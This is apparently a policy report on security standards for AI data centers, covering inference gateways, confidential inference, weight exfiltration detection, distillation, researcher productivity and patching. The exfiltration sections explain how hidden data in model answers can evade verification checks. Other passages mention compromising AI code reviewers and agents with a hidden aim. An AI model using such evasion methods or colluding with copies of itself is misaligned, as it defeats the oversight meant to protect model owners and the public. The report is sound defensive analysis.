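A public service can't accept RAND's restrictions. For such sites, Guo and Tomlinson rely on the AI gateway, the server through which outside requests reach the models. They call it a "critical security chokepoint" and want operators to monitor it rigorously.

The gateway reads the content, so it can apply checks that a diode can't, such as whether an answer is grounded in the documents it is supposed to rely on. Its rate limit on requests also helps against attackers who flood a service with questions that take a lot of computing to answer.

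It is also an attractive target. Guo and Tomlinson list weak authentication, poor configuration and incomplete inventories of interfaces among its main vulnerabilities. Older gateways have the same problems, but authorization is harder here. A bank's software can check whether a customer may open a particular account because the request names the account. A prompt is long, general and written in ordinary language, so a simple rule can't always determine what the customer is asking the model to do.

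Some traffic bypasses the main entry point. Agents inside the site may call a model directly, and for that case Guo and Tomlinson would also allow a gateway in the computing zone. Services that fetch documents during a request also exchange data with outside systems. An operator who monitored only the chat traffic could miss both routes.

The gateway design depends on a trustworthy operator whose software mostly works. An intruder who took over the gateway could read customers' conversations, though the weights would still be on other machines. Draft SP 800-239 doesn't specify which grade of attacker a gateway should withstand.

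### Confidential inference

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the model's owner, the user and the provider that runs the machines each treat the other two as possible thieves. The model's owner and the user release their secrets only to an enclave, a hardware-isolated area, and only after attestation has verified which program it is running.

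A request would go through these steps:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and stores them with the provider.
2. The provider starts the enclave, which contains a program for loading and running models.
3. The enclave sends its proof and a newly made public key to a key server.
4. The key server checks the proof and returns the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
5. The user's software also checks the enclave's proof, then encrypts the request for it.
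6. The enclave runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

Attestation can't show that the program is trustworthy, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party that relies on the program to be able to inspect its source code, which must contain no secrets. They also recommend a reproducible build, so that each party can compile the code and check that the result is identical to the program in use. Otherwise, whoever compiled the program could add hidden code that leaks the weights or the user's data.

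The key server is the other weak point. A cloud provider's key service is convenient, but an attacker with an administrator's account could edit its access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. The owner could instead run a key server on its own machine, but such a server is difficult to build well and adds an outside connection. The third option is to keep the keys inside the enclave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's 2024 benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. The operator also has to withdraw access from retired versions of the enclave, because an attacker could restart an old one with a known flaw and use it to get the weights.

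Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which a small trusted program decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator, while most of the server's software stays outside that program and can change often. Not every accelerator supported confidential computing, so Anthropic would still rely on its providers to secure the building and the software that separates the virtual machines. A dishonest provider might defeat either protection. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, describes confidential inference as a service in which "no party needs to trust another" with confidential information, which overstates what the version Anthropic was building would achieve. Anthropic called the work early research and gave no date for using it.

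Companies already sell services that protect users' data. Cohere's *Security Model* describes one, Model Vault Encrypted, which is designed to hide prompts and answers even from the infrastructure operator.

This kind of privacy conflicts with the monitored gateway. If the user encrypts a request all the way to the enclave, the gateway can count and time the messages but can't read them. Any screening of their content has to happen inside the protected area, which makes the trusted program larger and harder to inspect. Anthropic's design has a separate server that decrypts each request, processes it and encrypts it again, so that server needs protection too. The company was also considering having the trusted program run only requests signed by a safety classifier, a model that screens for dangerous content.

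### A million tokens a second

All of these designs leave open the channel that carries answers to users. An intruder who controls the machine that writes the answers can hide pieces of the weights in them, and no firewall will block the answers without shutting down the service.

Suppose a public service produces a million tokens per second at four bytes each. It sends out 4 megabytes per second, so the limit on outgoing data can't be lower than that. At that rate, the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples could leave in under three days:

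10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ (4 × 10<sup>6</sup> bytes per second) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

By comparison, an internal service for 50 analysts, each receiving 50 tokens per second, sends out 10 kilobytes per second. The same theft would take 3.2 years at that rate, so the cap protects this service well but does little for the public one.

These are worst cases for the defender because they assume the thief uses every byte and receives every answer. A thief whose accounts received 1% of the public service's output would need 289 days. Operators should therefore limit each customer's share as well as the total. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that compression followed by retraining could shrink the weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, so a cap based on the full file size is too loose.

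The operator of a large service can also check its answers for hidden data. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed that the operator can fix in advance. A separate, trusted server can then run the same request with the same seed and check whether the public server returned the expected tokens. Data hidden in an answer changes some of its tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, for one 30-billion-weight model, such checks would reduce the amount of data a thief could hide in the answers to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, making a theft take at least 200 times as long. Checking an answer also takes less processing time than generating it, because the trusted server can process the finished answer in one pass instead of producing it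 token by token.

The table applies that figure to services of different sizes. It assumes a one-terabyte model and a thief who receives all the output.

| Service | Tokens per second | Outgoing data | Theft with a cap alone | Theft with a cap and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 analysts | 2,500 | 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | Over 600 years |
| Medium-sized business service | 100,000 | 400 kB/s | 29 days | 16 years |
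| Public service | 1 million | 4 MB/s | 2.9 days | 1.6 years |
| Very large public service | 10 million | 40 MB/s | 7 hours | 58 days |

Even with the checks, the public service has only half the protection that the analysts get from the cap alone. The very large service would need stricter checks or limits on each customer. Compression would shorten all of these times.

The checks are harder in practice because even two uncompromised servers don't always agree. Tiny differences in arithmetic can change which token is chosen when the candidates are nearly tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of answers from uncompromised servers, depending on the model, so an alarm triggered by every mismatch would be useless. Their method instead adds up evidence over many answers and keeps the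 chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, which was 1% in the tests.

The method raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers when the thief didn't know the seed. A thief who knew the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token sometimes went unnoticed for all 250 answers in the test. At 0.03 bits per token, the service generating a million tokens per second would need more than eight years to leak a terabyte, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method can't prevent the theft of small secrets, which is another reason to keep keys in protected hardware.

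Both groups tested models with no more than 32 billion weights, so the figures for a frontier model could differ. Rinberg and colleagues also point out that the check can't detect a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behavior, since the trusted server would then produce the same answer.

Counting tokens does not detect data sent out through packet timing or unused header fields. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway that would remove these channels, intended for auditors who want to know what a cluster has been computing. An inference site could use the same kind of gateway to guard against theft.

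### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training an imitation on a model's answers, requires no break-in, and even perfect protection of the weights does not prevent it. The copy is usually considerably worse than the original, as Brown and colleagues note, but it may still be good enough to sell, and it costs much less to make. Guo and Tomlinson cite cases Anthropic has flagged and want data centers that host models to try to detect such attacks.

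A cap on total output doesn't help here. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker wants a billion tokens of answers. The million-token service produces that many in 17 minutes. Spread over 1,000 accounts and 30 days, they come to about 33,000 tokens per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily use. At the analysts' service, a billion tokens would be more than four and a half days of the entire output, so somebody would probably notice.

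A data center standard can still require the operator to log each request with its answer, as Guo and Tomlinson recommend, and to look for accounts that ask similar questions or share payment details. It can also require the operator to verify the identity of heavy users, set limits for each customer instead of each account, and withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, which would teach the imitator how the model reached its answers. Withholding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking it.

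The logs also need protection. At 4 megabytes per second, the public service would add about 346 gigabytes of answers to them every day, each paired with its question. A thief who stole the logs could use them as a training set for distillation without ever opening an account. A standard that requires complete logs should therefore also specify how long the operator keeps them and who can read them, and require nearly as much protection for them as for the model.

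A regular test would be a better requirement than having an assessor verify that the logs and limits exist, which wouldn't show whether the operator can catch anyone with them. In the test, a hired team would try to collect a large set of answers through ordinary accounts, and the operator would report how much the team got before anyone noticed.

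## Keeping researchers productive under strict controls

A site that only runs finished models can keep its software fixed for months. But researchers write new code every day, try it on a model and change it, so every extra approval slows some of their work.

### Four things a company can measure

"Productivity" is too vague for a standard. A company can measure at least four parts of it, and different controls affect each one.

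| Part of productivity | Possible measure | Controls that cost the most |
|---|---|---|
| Computing throughput | Share of the accelerators' time spent on useful calculation | Encryption inside the cluster, heavy logging, malware scans |
| Time from idea to experiment | Hours from finished code to a first result | Code review and signing, two-person approval, the limit on outgoing data |
| Access to outside tools | Days from requesting a software package or paper to using it | The ban on external connections, screening of incoming data |
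| Hiring | Days from a job offer to full access; candidates who decline | Vetting, escorts, limits on where people can work |

Lost throughput is the easiest of these losses to make up, because a company can buy more accelerators. Confidential computing, for example, reduces throughput by only a few percent when a recent chip runs a trained model with suitable software. Buying accelerators doesn't help, however, when a researcher is waiting for someone to approve her code.

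The SL5 draft (Thiergart et al.) allows new employees provisional access while vetting continues, if the company adds compensating safeguards. A new employee might therefore start on less sensitive models within days.

### How NIST adapted its controls for supercomputers

Supercomputer centers dealt with this problem before AI companies did. Adamson's Oak Ridge National Laboratory slides, *HPC Cybersecurity Best Practices*, note that an ordinary business can sacrifice computing performance for security more easily than a supercomputer center can. Security tools that work well in business also tend to work poorly on supercomputers.

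NIST's general guidance for these centers is SP 800-223, *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli et al., 2024). It warns that scientists may value security only as long as it doesn't significantly slow the machine or impede research. It recommends testing how much each security tool slows the system. It also recommends including security in the original design, because tools added later tend to slow the system more than those built into its own software. It advises operators to apply different rules to different kinds of machines.

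The supercomputer overlay, SP 800-234, applies this approach to individual controls. NIST describes the final version of May 2026 as "performance-conscious." Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, the draft from a year earlier, explain each change. Three examples show how the draft protects computing speed, and what an AI company would give up by copying it:

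- **Logging in again (IA-11).** Business systems often make users log in again after a set time, but this could interrupt a job that runs for weeks. The draft notes that operators often set the limit "to infinity" and suggests compensating measures such as a screen lock. Administrators in the management zone must still log in again as normal.
- **Event logs (AU-2).** Thousands of machines working on one job can record the same event thousands of times. The draft tells operators to remove duplicates and lets them log fewer kinds of events if the risk is tolerable. The management zone gets the most detailed logs, while the computing and storage zones get the lowest priority.
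- **Traffic inspection (AC-4).** A firewall that examines every packet can slow a large transfer. The draft suggests that operators can sometimes inspect a copy of the traffic and let the original pass unimpeded.

The draft also accepts that encrypting traffic inside the system may not be practical yet, and suggests private networks as a substitute.

These are sensible choices for a machine that simulates the climate, but some would be risky for one that holds a valuable model. The weights are in the computing and storage zones, where the overlay gives logging the lowest priority. Inspecting a copy of the traffic can reveal a theft but can't block it. The draft also describes intermediate results as having "little innate value," which is often true of a simulation's intermediate results but not of a model checkpoint.

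NIST will have to decide which of these choices to keep, because Guo and Tomlinson intend to use both supercomputer documents in developing guidelines for AI data centers. They have already moved away from the overlay's approach to logging. They want automatic, real-time records wherever anyone or anything accesses the data, without a loss of computing throughput, but they don't explain how an operator could achieve both.

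### Only signed code beside the weights

The supercomputer overlay and the SL5 draft differ most clearly on CM-7(5), a control that blocks all software not on an approved list. Scientists constantly write and change their own programs, so Guo and colleagues consider such a list impractical at many supercomputer centers. Their overlay lets operators allow users' own software and relies on isolation instead. Users' programs run without special privileges and stay out of the storage and management zones.

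The SL5 draft enforces the list strictly inside Weight Enclaves, the inner networks where systems can read a covered model's weights. Developers must test their code, and the company must sign it cryptographically, before it enters an enclave. The draft also bans interactive coding there. Many researchers work in notebooks, programs that run each line as soon as they type it. Someone using a notebook inside an enclave could write a few lines to copy the weights or hide them in an innocent-looking result, and nobody else would see the code before it ran.

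In the rest of the SL5 Network, the draft allows experiments that haven't passed "the full human review process" to run on confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. For software outside those machines, the company applies the principle of an approved list but may weigh security against development speed.

This is a good compromise for a company whose researchers mostly work with small models, because the rules that slow researchers most apply only to work that needs a covered model's weights. It protects ideas less well, because research code and results are spread across the outer network.

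The draft sets no limit on how long a review may take. It requires testing "appropriate to the nation-state threat model" and leaves the details to the company. One company could sign code after ten minutes of automated tests, while another could take a week and have two engineers read every line. A later version could require companies to record the typical wait, so that an assessor could tell whether reviews are too slow to work with or too quick to be thorough.

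### An interpretability researcher's day

Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally, often by recording the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes text. They need access to the model's internals, so the enclave rules affect them more than most of their colleagues. The times and sizes in this example are invented.

The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls wherever people use the SL5 Network. Researchers therefore have to leave their phones outside. If they want to discuss protected work with a colleague in another city, they will probably have to write over the network.

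She spends the morning on a program that looks for signs that a model knows it is being tested. She tries it on a small model outside the enclaves, where she can run unreviewed code on a confined machine and fix mistakes immediately. She also wants a new open-source charting package but carries on without it, because it has to go to a separate staging area, where software screens it for hostile content and a person may have to examine it if the software raises an alarm.

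At eleven she submits her program for testing and signing so that it can run on the covered model. The approval takes two hours. Her program originally saved every number the model calculated, but the limit on outgoing data makes this impractical. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token, then one token generates about 3.3 megabytes:

100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 3,276,800 bytes

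At 10 kilobytes per second, the data for a 1,000-token text would take almost four days to leave the enclave. A researcher has therefore rewritten her program to analyze the data inside the enclave and send out a one-megabyte summary, which takes 100 seconds.

The summary contains an unexpected result. In a notebook she could investigate it at once, but now she has to change the program and wait for another approval. If each round takes ten minutes of editing and five minutes of computing, she could complete 32 rounds in an eight-hour day with a notebook, but only three if each round also includes a two-hour wait. She can do other work while she waits, so her total output falls by much less. But if each question depends on the last answer, the same 32 rounds would take about nine days instead of one.

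The company could shorten the researcher's wait by approving a general analysis tool and letting her change its settings without another review. If she could choose the layers, the texts and the type of summary, most of her follow-up questions would need no new code. The tool would have to stay fairly limited, because one that accepted any formula she typed would in effect be an interactive coding environment.

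### An automated research agent's day

The draft's main example of unreviewed research is an AI agent that designs and runs its own experiments. If the agent uses a covered model, the model has to run inside an enclave, but the agent's experiments run on confined machines outside it, and nobody needs to read the code first. The agent therefore gets results faster than the interpretability researcher, as long as its experiments don't need the covered model's weights.

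The limit on outgoing data is unlikely to slow down an AI agent that writes experiments. If the agent writes 400 experiments in a day, each with 20 kilobytes of code, sending all 8 megabytes at 10 kilobytes per second takes about 13 minutes. The agent can't browse the web, but the company can keep screened copies of manuals and papers inside the network. An AI company can also run its own coding models there, so it would lose less from isolation than a business that depends on outside AI services.

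Human review becomes the bottleneck when an experiment looks promising enough to try on the covered model. If 5% of the 400 experiments reach this stage and each review takes half an hour, the agent creates ten hours of review work every day. A thousand agents would need 1,250 full-time code reviewers.

A company in this position would want AI models to review most code. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could design inputs to compromise AI code reviewers. A copy of an agent's own model would also be a poor check on that agent, since both might share the same flaw or hidden aim. Guo and Tomlinson treat autonomous agents as potential insiders and want a human to give final approval for critical actions, such as deploying a model. A company could reserve its reviewers for code that reads or changes weights in a new way, and rely on automated tests for small variations on approved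 programs.

The agent's experiments could also produce a model capable enough to need SL5 protection itself. If this happened on a machine outside the enclaves, the new weights would lack that protection from the start. The company would therefore have to estimate before training how capable a model might become, and run the larger experiments in an enclave, where the slower rules apply.

### Slower research or a stolen lead

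The main argument against strict rules is that a careful company may fall behind a careless one, which would leave the most capable model among the least protected. Thiergart takes this risk seriously and has called the loss of productivity from government-style compartmentalization "prohibitive."

But if a company's security is weak, its research may end up benefiting its rivals. Thiergart cited an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. She also expects sabotage to become more tempting as AI speeds up research. A company might never recover from a delay of days, weeks or months at a critical time, though she acknowledged that nobody knows how long the delay would have to be. Hidden sabotage could also waste computing time for months, so poor security can itself slow research.

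A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose strict rules slow a company by 10%, which costs it 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out its whole lead over a rival. The rules then protect the lead, on average, if:

reduction in the yearly chance of theft > months lost per year ÷ lead in months

The rules have to cut the chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points if the company has a six-month lead, for example from 30% to 10%, and by 60 points if it has a two-month lead. Companies in a close race therefore have the weakest commercial reason to accept strict rules, even though the public may have just as much to lose from a theft. The calculation leaves out sabotage, which can hurt a company with no lead. It also assumes that the rival doesn't slow down. If both companies followed the same rules, neither would lose ground to the other, though both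 might lose ground to a foreign competitor.

Staff may also get around rules they find unreasonable. The SL5 Network has no outside connection, so they couldn't paste code into an outside chatbot. But two busy colleagues could still approve each other's requests without reading them, or a team could discuss its work in a café because video calls are banned at their desks.

The company's managers have an easier way around the rules, because the company decides which models are covered. If the enclave is too slow, they can raise the threshold to keep the next model out of it, and the draft as written allows this. An assessor should ask which models fell just below the threshold and who decided to keep them outside the enclave.

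Starting work on strict controls early should reduce their effect on productivity. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an online post for chief information security officers, argues that waiting until security is critical would hurt productivity more, because engineers would have to use whatever the company could put together quickly. The post offers no data, but its argument is consistent with NIST's advice to supercomputer centers and supports the SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare now and activate the strictest rules later. Preparation would need to include practice, since researchers who first encountered the signing process during an emergency would probably be slow at it.

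### Evidence on the cost to research

Benchmarks measure how much confidential computing slows calculations, but the evidence on strict controls' other effects on productivity is mostly opinion. Neither the SL5 draft nor the 2025 draft of the supercomputer overlay estimates how much its rules would delay a researcher or cites a measured delay from an AI developer, a national laboratory or a classified program. A company can't tell from Thiergart's word "prohibitive" whether to expect a slowdown of 5% or 50%.

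Anthropic has made the most direct attempt by a developer to measure lost productivity, by running trial workloads in prototype isolated environments. Supercomputer centers may also have useful experience. NIST's *5th High Performance Computing Security Workshop Final Agenda* (2025) includes a talk from the University of Bristol about following SP 800-223 at a newly built AI supercomputing site, where security could be part of the original design. The program for NIST's July 2026 workshop lists a talk by Lowell Wofford of Amazon's cloud business, who co-wrote SP 800-223. The talk, "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?", is billed as a comparison of security patterns in supercomputing and AI, but the program doesn't include his answer or any measurements.

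The SL5 Task Force may produce better evidence. It plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with leading AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training program MATS. The page also advertises a research role building and benchmarking air gaps.

A useful benchmark would give similar teams the same research tasks, with one team on the company's normal network and the other in the prototype. The teams would swap places after a few months so that differences in skill didn't distort the result. They would record how long they waited for approvals and outside software, as well as how fast their jobs ran. Timing only the jobs would miss the two hours that the interpretability researcher waited to run a five-minute program.

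## Replacing hardware and updating software, data and the standard itself

Conventional assessments usually approve a system as it stood on the day of the assessment. An AI data center starts to differ from the assessed system almost immediately, and its parts change at very different speeds. Waiting two hours for approval of new code slows a researcher down, and can be dangerous if the code fixes a security flaw.

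| What changes | How often | The trouble with approving a fixed configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware | Within days of a serious flaw becoming known | Installing the fix departs from the approved version, and waiting leaves the flaw open |
| Failed parts | Every day | Each replacement is a device that nobody has assessed |
| Accelerator generations | Every year or two | New chips bring new firmware, racks and cooling, and often better security |
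| Buildings and built-in chip features | Every several years | The company has to commit to them before the standard is finished |

AI data centers replace accelerators so often that an assessor's list of serial numbers would be out of date by the next morning. A workable standard must therefore require approval of the process for making changes as well as the configuration.

### How government approvals handle change

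US agencies traditionally reauthorized a system every three years or after a significant change. That schedule suits a payroll system better than a cloud service, and both FedRAMP and the Defense Department have moved away from it.

Under rules introduced in 2025, FedRAMP sorts changes to a cloud service by their effect on risk. Routine changes, such as ordinary patches, need no special notice. Providers report moderate changes within ten business days of finishing them. They must give at least 30 business days' notice of a change that substantially alters the service's risk, but generally don't have to wait for permission. The 2026 rules still require formal notice of significant changes.

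This approach would suit an AI cluster fairly well. Replacing a failed accelerator with an identical one would be routine, while moving to a new generation of accelerators would probably need advance notice. Six weeks is short compared with the time it takes to order and install thousands of chips.

The Defense Department's cloud rules can require a new review after a significant change, but a 2022 memorandum also allows continuous authorization. To qualify, a system's owners must monitor its controls continuously, actively defend it against attacks, and build its software through an approved, secure process. The authorizing official then approves that process instead of each release. In 2025 the department announced a wider scheme that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring.

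A company using the SL5 standard could copy this by having its security chief approve the process for testing and signing code. The process would then become a target, because an attacker who controlled it could get malicious code signed. Reporting would also be harder, because the SL5 Network has no outside connections. Continuous authorization works best when officials can see live data from the system, but staff would have to carry reports out by hand.

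Version 0.1 leaves most of this unspecified. Thiergart and colleagues did not include SP 800-53's controls on fixing flaws or managing changes among their 43 controls, and they set no deadline for installing patches. A later version should fill these gaps.

### A patch enters an isolated network

Suppose a chip maker fixes a flaw in the driver that runs on hosts in a Weight Enclave. An ordinary company's servers might download the fix overnight. Under the SL5 draft, it would go through several stages:

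1. Staff receive the fix in a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems.
2. Software screens it for hostile content. If the screening raises an alarm or fails, the fix goes into quarantine for possible human review.
3. The company tests the new driver, preferably on a few spare hosts of the same type.
4. The company signs the tested version cryptographically.
5. Staff install it on the enclave's hosts, pausing or restarting the jobs that use them.

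The company should also remove the old driver from its list of approved software. Otherwise, an intruder could reinstall the signed but flawed version.

As an illustration, if screening takes two hours, testing a day, signing half a day and installation two days, the patch is installed in less than four days. A company could save most of a day by testing urgent fixes around the clock, and it could install them when a training run is stopping anyway.

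The company has less control over accelerator firmware because only the manufacturer can sign it, so the company can't write its own emergency fix. If the manufacturer is slow to release one, the company can only turn off the affected feature, restrict access to the machines or accept the risk.

Patching the encryptors between sites may also leave them without a valid FIPS 140-3 certificate, because each certificate covers only particular versions of a device's hardware and firmware. The company would then have to choose between a validated device with a known flaw and a repaired one that isn't validated. The draft requires validation but has no rule for this case. A later version could allow the repaired device for a limited time while the manufacturer gets it validated.

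Delaying updates sometimes improves security. Guo and Tomlinson cite an attack on PyTorch, a widely used AI programming framework. Attackers published a malicious package that PyTorch's nightly test versions installed automatically between December 25 and 30, 2022. A company that held every package in staging for a week would probably have heard about the attack before using the package. A sensible rule would therefore let urgent security fixes through quickly and delay new features.

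### How soon attackers use a known flaw

Guo and Tomlinson warn that companies have less time to patch flaws than they used to. They write that the mean time from public disclosure of a flaw to its first confirmed use in an attack "has decreased by more than 1,000 since 2018", but give no unit. Their figure comes from Zero Day Clock, a website that combines public lists of flaws that attackers have used.

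According to ZeroDayClock's *Methodology*, the mean was 830 days for flaws numbered in 2018 and 2.4 days for those numbered in 2026, as of an audit in May. A drop of 1,000 days is impossible from a starting point of 830, so NIST probably means a factor of 1,000. The May figures give a factor of only about 350:

830 days ÷ 2.4 days ≈ 346

The site's mean kept falling after May, which may explain the difference. By August it was −23 hours, according to Gerlach's *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (2026). A negative mean indicates that attacks came before disclosure on average, so a factor is no longer a meaningful comparison.

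These figures probably exaggerate the change. The May figure for 2026 covers only 44 flaws, none of which could have been public for much more than four months, whereas attackers have had eight years to start using a flaw from 2018. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026), a critical blog post, adds that few organizations tracked such attacks in 2018 and that the site uses unreliable disclosure dates. For 2024, the site counted 320 flaws that attackers had used by the day of disclosure, compared with 89 in the commercial database Jericho works on. Jericho has an interest in showing that a rival's data is worse, but the problem with the dates is real.

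Google's data shows a drop of 70 days instead of more than 800. Its mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and its security business Mandiant estimates the latest figure at −7 days, according to Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*. In either case, defenders should assume that a skilled attacker may already be using a flaw when the patch comes out.

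If so, even a company that patches within an hour needs other protection. Isolation provides some, because a remote attacker can't send anything directly to a flawed driver inside an enclave. A four-day delay is therefore much less dangerous there than on a public web server, though a malicious insider or an intruder already in the network could still exploit the flaw.

Some equipment needs faster patching, such as the screening software in the staging area, which opens files from strangers, and the encryptors, which connect to lines outside the building. Kutscher reports that espionage groups target devices at the edge of a network, which often can't run ordinary security software. Some of their malware stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while many organizations keep logs for only 90 days. A company should therefore keep the logs from its encryptors and gateways for well over a year.

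Speed is only part of the problem. Mandiant found that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organizational failures.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

In October 2026, operators around the world had to patch PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In August 2026, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a way to take over servers with such bugs.

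Developers prepared the PHP fix in secret for about ten weeks. It changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The public got one day's notice of the release, and PHP's security team reserved the right to publish earlier if details leaked (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). The first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17, four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

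The feared wave of mass break-ins did not follow immediately. Whittaker attributes this to the secrecy, which largely held, and to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. Many servers remained unpatched at the end of October. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The mild outcome is only weak evidence that it had, because many operators patched quickly and the largest hosting companies received the fix before the public did.

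A Weight Enclave would probably not run PHP, but the same thing could happen to software it does run. Reviewing 10,000 lines at an illustrative 200 lines an hour would take 50 hours of work. The company would probably have to trust the developers' review and focus on testing, which weakens the idea that it checks everything before signing. It could also seek early access to fixes, as the hosting companies had, to finish testing before the flaw became public.

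InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to confirm it had worked. Operators of an enclave should be able to tell immediately whether they run PHP by checking the enclave's list of approved software.

A company may reasonably postpone fixing a flaw because it looks too hard to exploit or because it is on an isolated network that no outsider can reach. AI models are getting better at turning such flaws into working attacks, so the company should review its postponed fixes regularly.

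### Fourteen failed accelerators a day

In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, an illustrative failure rate of 5% a year means about 14 replacements a day:

100,000 × 0.05 ÷ 365 ≈ 13.7

The real rate may be higher. Meta reported in 2024 that a cluster of 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours. Meta traced roughly 59% of them to the GPUs and their memory. If each of these had required a new GPU, the replacement rate would have been about 10% a year, or 28 GPUs a day in a cluster of 100,000. A restart clears some faults, so the actual rate was probably lower.

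Under the SL5 draft's two-person rule for Red Zones, 14 repairs a day of 45 minutes each take 21 hours of escorts' time. Three people on duty could manage that, but failed drives, cables, power supplies and network cards add more repairs.

The company could save escorts' time by repairing machines once a week. Suppose each failure takes a host with eight accelerators out of service, and the host waits three and a half days on average:

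14 × 8 × 3.5 = 392 idle accelerators

That is about 0.4% of the cluster, a small loss in exchange for fewer visits. But newer designs join 72 accelerators in a rack. If every failure stopped a whole rack, an average of about 3,500 accelerators would be idle, or 3.5% of the cluster. The company would then want more frequent repairs and software that lets the rest of the rack keep working.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend spare hardware, continuous monitoring of jobs, and recovery software that restarts only the failed tasks. These measures are for reliability, but they also help security, because staff have time to follow the access rules when a cluster can work around a failed machine. Without them, a failure at night can leave thousands of accelerators idle, which gives the engineer on duty a strong reason to go in alone.

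### Checking suppliers and spare parts

Each replacement gives an attacker another chance to get an altered part into the building. For suppliers, the SL5 draft relies mainly on SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply-chain risk. The company keeps an inventory of its suppliers, ranks them by how critical their products are, and assesses them continuously. Its contracts pass the security requirements down to subcontractors. It also investigates its suppliers' suppliers and others further up the chain.

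Before using critical hardware, the company also checks for counterfeits and verifies where components came from. But it tests only a sample of its accelerators, and a sample is good at finding a widespread defect but poor at finding a few altered chips. If the company tests a share *f* of its chips, *k* of them are altered and the test always works, then:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

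If the company tests a random 1% of its chips and 300 have been altered, the chance of testing at least one altered chip is about 95%. With ten altered chips, the chance is less than 10%, and a careful spy would alter as few as possible. The company should therefore also protect chips during delivery and limit what any single accelerator can do.

Keeping spares in stock would reduce the risk of tampering. If the company orders a part only after a failure, an attacker may be able to predict when it will arrive and tamper with it on the way. The company can inspect spares bought in advance without delaying repairs. If 5% of its accelerators needed replacing each year, the cluster would need about 5,000 spares annually. The stock would also have to last after the manufacturer stopped making that model.

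The market limits what a company can demand of its suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson describe the hardware supply chain as "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured" and attribute this to intense demand and short innovation cycles. The draft requires diverse suppliers only where feasible. A company could buy accelerators from two manufacturers to reduce its dependence on either, but it would then need two sets of spares, tests and low-level software, and it would struggle to use both kinds in one training run.

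IAPS is particularly concerned about parts made in China but warns that attackers can also tamper with products made elsewhere. The risk extends to cables, cooling equipment and power systems, which a buyer might inspect less carefully than accelerators. China could also cut off the supply, which would do more harm to a cluster that needs replacements every day. IAPS wants governments to map this dependence and then move production to more trusted places. A company could start by working out which parts it would run out of first.

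The draft suggests custom development for critical components that no supplier can provide safely. It also advises keeping the source code, build scripts and tests so the company can maintain a component itself. Custom development is realistic for a small gateway or management software, but few companies could design their own accelerator.

Failed parts also need protection when they leave the data center. Most accelerator memory loses its contents without power, but a drive may still hold checkpoints, and a broken accelerator may still contain secret keys. The company should remove the device's identity from its list of trusted hardware, then erase or destroy the part. Destroying it can forfeit the warranty, because manufacturers often want failed parts back before they honor one. At an illustrative $30,000 per accelerator, giving up the warranty on 5,000 a year would cost $150 million annually.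 SP 800-53 has a control on disposing of components, SR-12, but version 0.1 of the SL5 standard does not include it.

### New chips in old buildings

Companies have to request security features before "tapeout", when a chip's design goes to the factory. If a feature took three years to reach customers, a request made when the draft appeared in March 2026 would produce chips in 2029, the end of the period in which the task force wants SL5 to be possible. Two or three generations of accelerators without the feature could go on sale in the meantime.

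Version 0.1 mostly describes what a chip must do, such as preventing the host from reading protected memory, so it will not go out of date as quickly as a list of approved chips would. An assessor can apply the same test to each new generation. The company would still need a rule for older chips that fail the test, such as a deadline for removing them from the Weight Enclave.

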